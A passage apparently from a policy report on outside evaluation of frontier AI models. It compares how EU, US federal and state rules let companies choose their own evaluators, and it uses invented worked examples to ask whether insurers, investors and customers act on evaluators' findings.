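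| Rule | Must outsiders evaluate the model? | Who chooses them? | Who learns what they found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes, for companies that sign, with two exemptions | The company | The AI Office, and the public perhaps in summary |
| White House Accord | Each company has agreed to hire an auditor, but the Accord is not binding | The company | No dated commitment to publish |
| California and New York laws | No | The company, if it wants any | The public learns how far evaluators were involved, but not necessarily their findings |

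The company chooses the evaluator in every row, so none of these rules would remove the conflict of interest that made Gujarat's audits unreliable. The EU's rule comes closest, because an official can question the choice and the Commission can order its own evaluation.

### Insurers

Reliance on outside findings should be easiest to detect among insurers, because an insurer can adjust its price whenever its estimate of the risk changes, while a regulator usually has to choose whether to act.

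Suppose a policy would pay $500 million after a serious AI accident. The insurer thinks the yearly chance of an accident is 0.1% if the company's safety claim is true and 2% if it is false. If the insurer is 70% confident in the claim, the overall chance is 0.67% (0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 2%), and the expected payout is $3.35 million a year. In the earlier example, passing the strong test raised confidence to 92%, which would lower the expected payout to about $1.3 million. Passing the weak test would raise confidence only to 79% and lower the expected payout to about $2.5 million.

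In this invented example, the strong test saves about $2 million, which is more than the $1 million that Brundage and colleagues give as the starting cost of an audit at their second level. If insurers trusted such audits, companies would have a commercial reason to buy the more demanding kind. No insurer is publicly known to have offered a frontier developer a discount on these grounds.

The closest examples involve ordinary business uses of AI. Armilla, a Canadian company that arranges cover through the Lloyd's of London market, assesses a customer's AI model before insuring it against poor performance. AIUC, an American start-up, ties insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own standard. These evaluations do affect who gets cover, but they are part of the insurance product. They test whether a chatbot or agent will make costly mistakes, not whether a model could contribute to a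 catastrophe.

Insurers also have good reasons to avoid covering catastrophic risk even if they trust the evaluator. They have few past losses from which to estimate the chance of an accident, and one accident could affect many policyholders at once. A favourable report from METR would not remove these problems, so an insurer's refusal to cover a frontier company is weak evidence that the insurer distrusts METR.

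### Investors and customers

In its share-sale filing in early November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster research, which suggests it thought investors might care about the subject of METR's assessment. But the warning was Anthropic's own, and there is no public evidence that an investor bought, sold or changed a price because of METR's report. If Anthropic's shares begin to trade publicly, a report that its safeguards had failed would be a better test of investors' reliance on outside findings than one about faster research, which they might welcome.

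Companies that buy software often ask the seller for an independent report on its data security, and many will not sign a contract without one. These reports cover matters such as who can read a customer's files, but not whether a model would help build a weapon or deceive its developer. No large customer is publicly known to have adopted or dropped a frontier model because of an outside evaluator's finding on such a question.

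Customers and investors may rely on outside findings without it being visible, since they rarely publish their reasons. But ignoring a finding can also be rational, because a finding is useful to decision-makers only if it could change their choice. Suppose a bank is 70% confident in a safety claim and will use the model for sensitive work only if its confidence reaches 90%. The weak test would move its confidence to either 79% or 23%, so the bank would refuse either way and has no reason to read the report. The strong test could raise its confidence to 92% and change its decision. The people with the most at stake may therefore ignore evaluators who have brief, mostly black-box access, however much they respect those evaluators' honesty.
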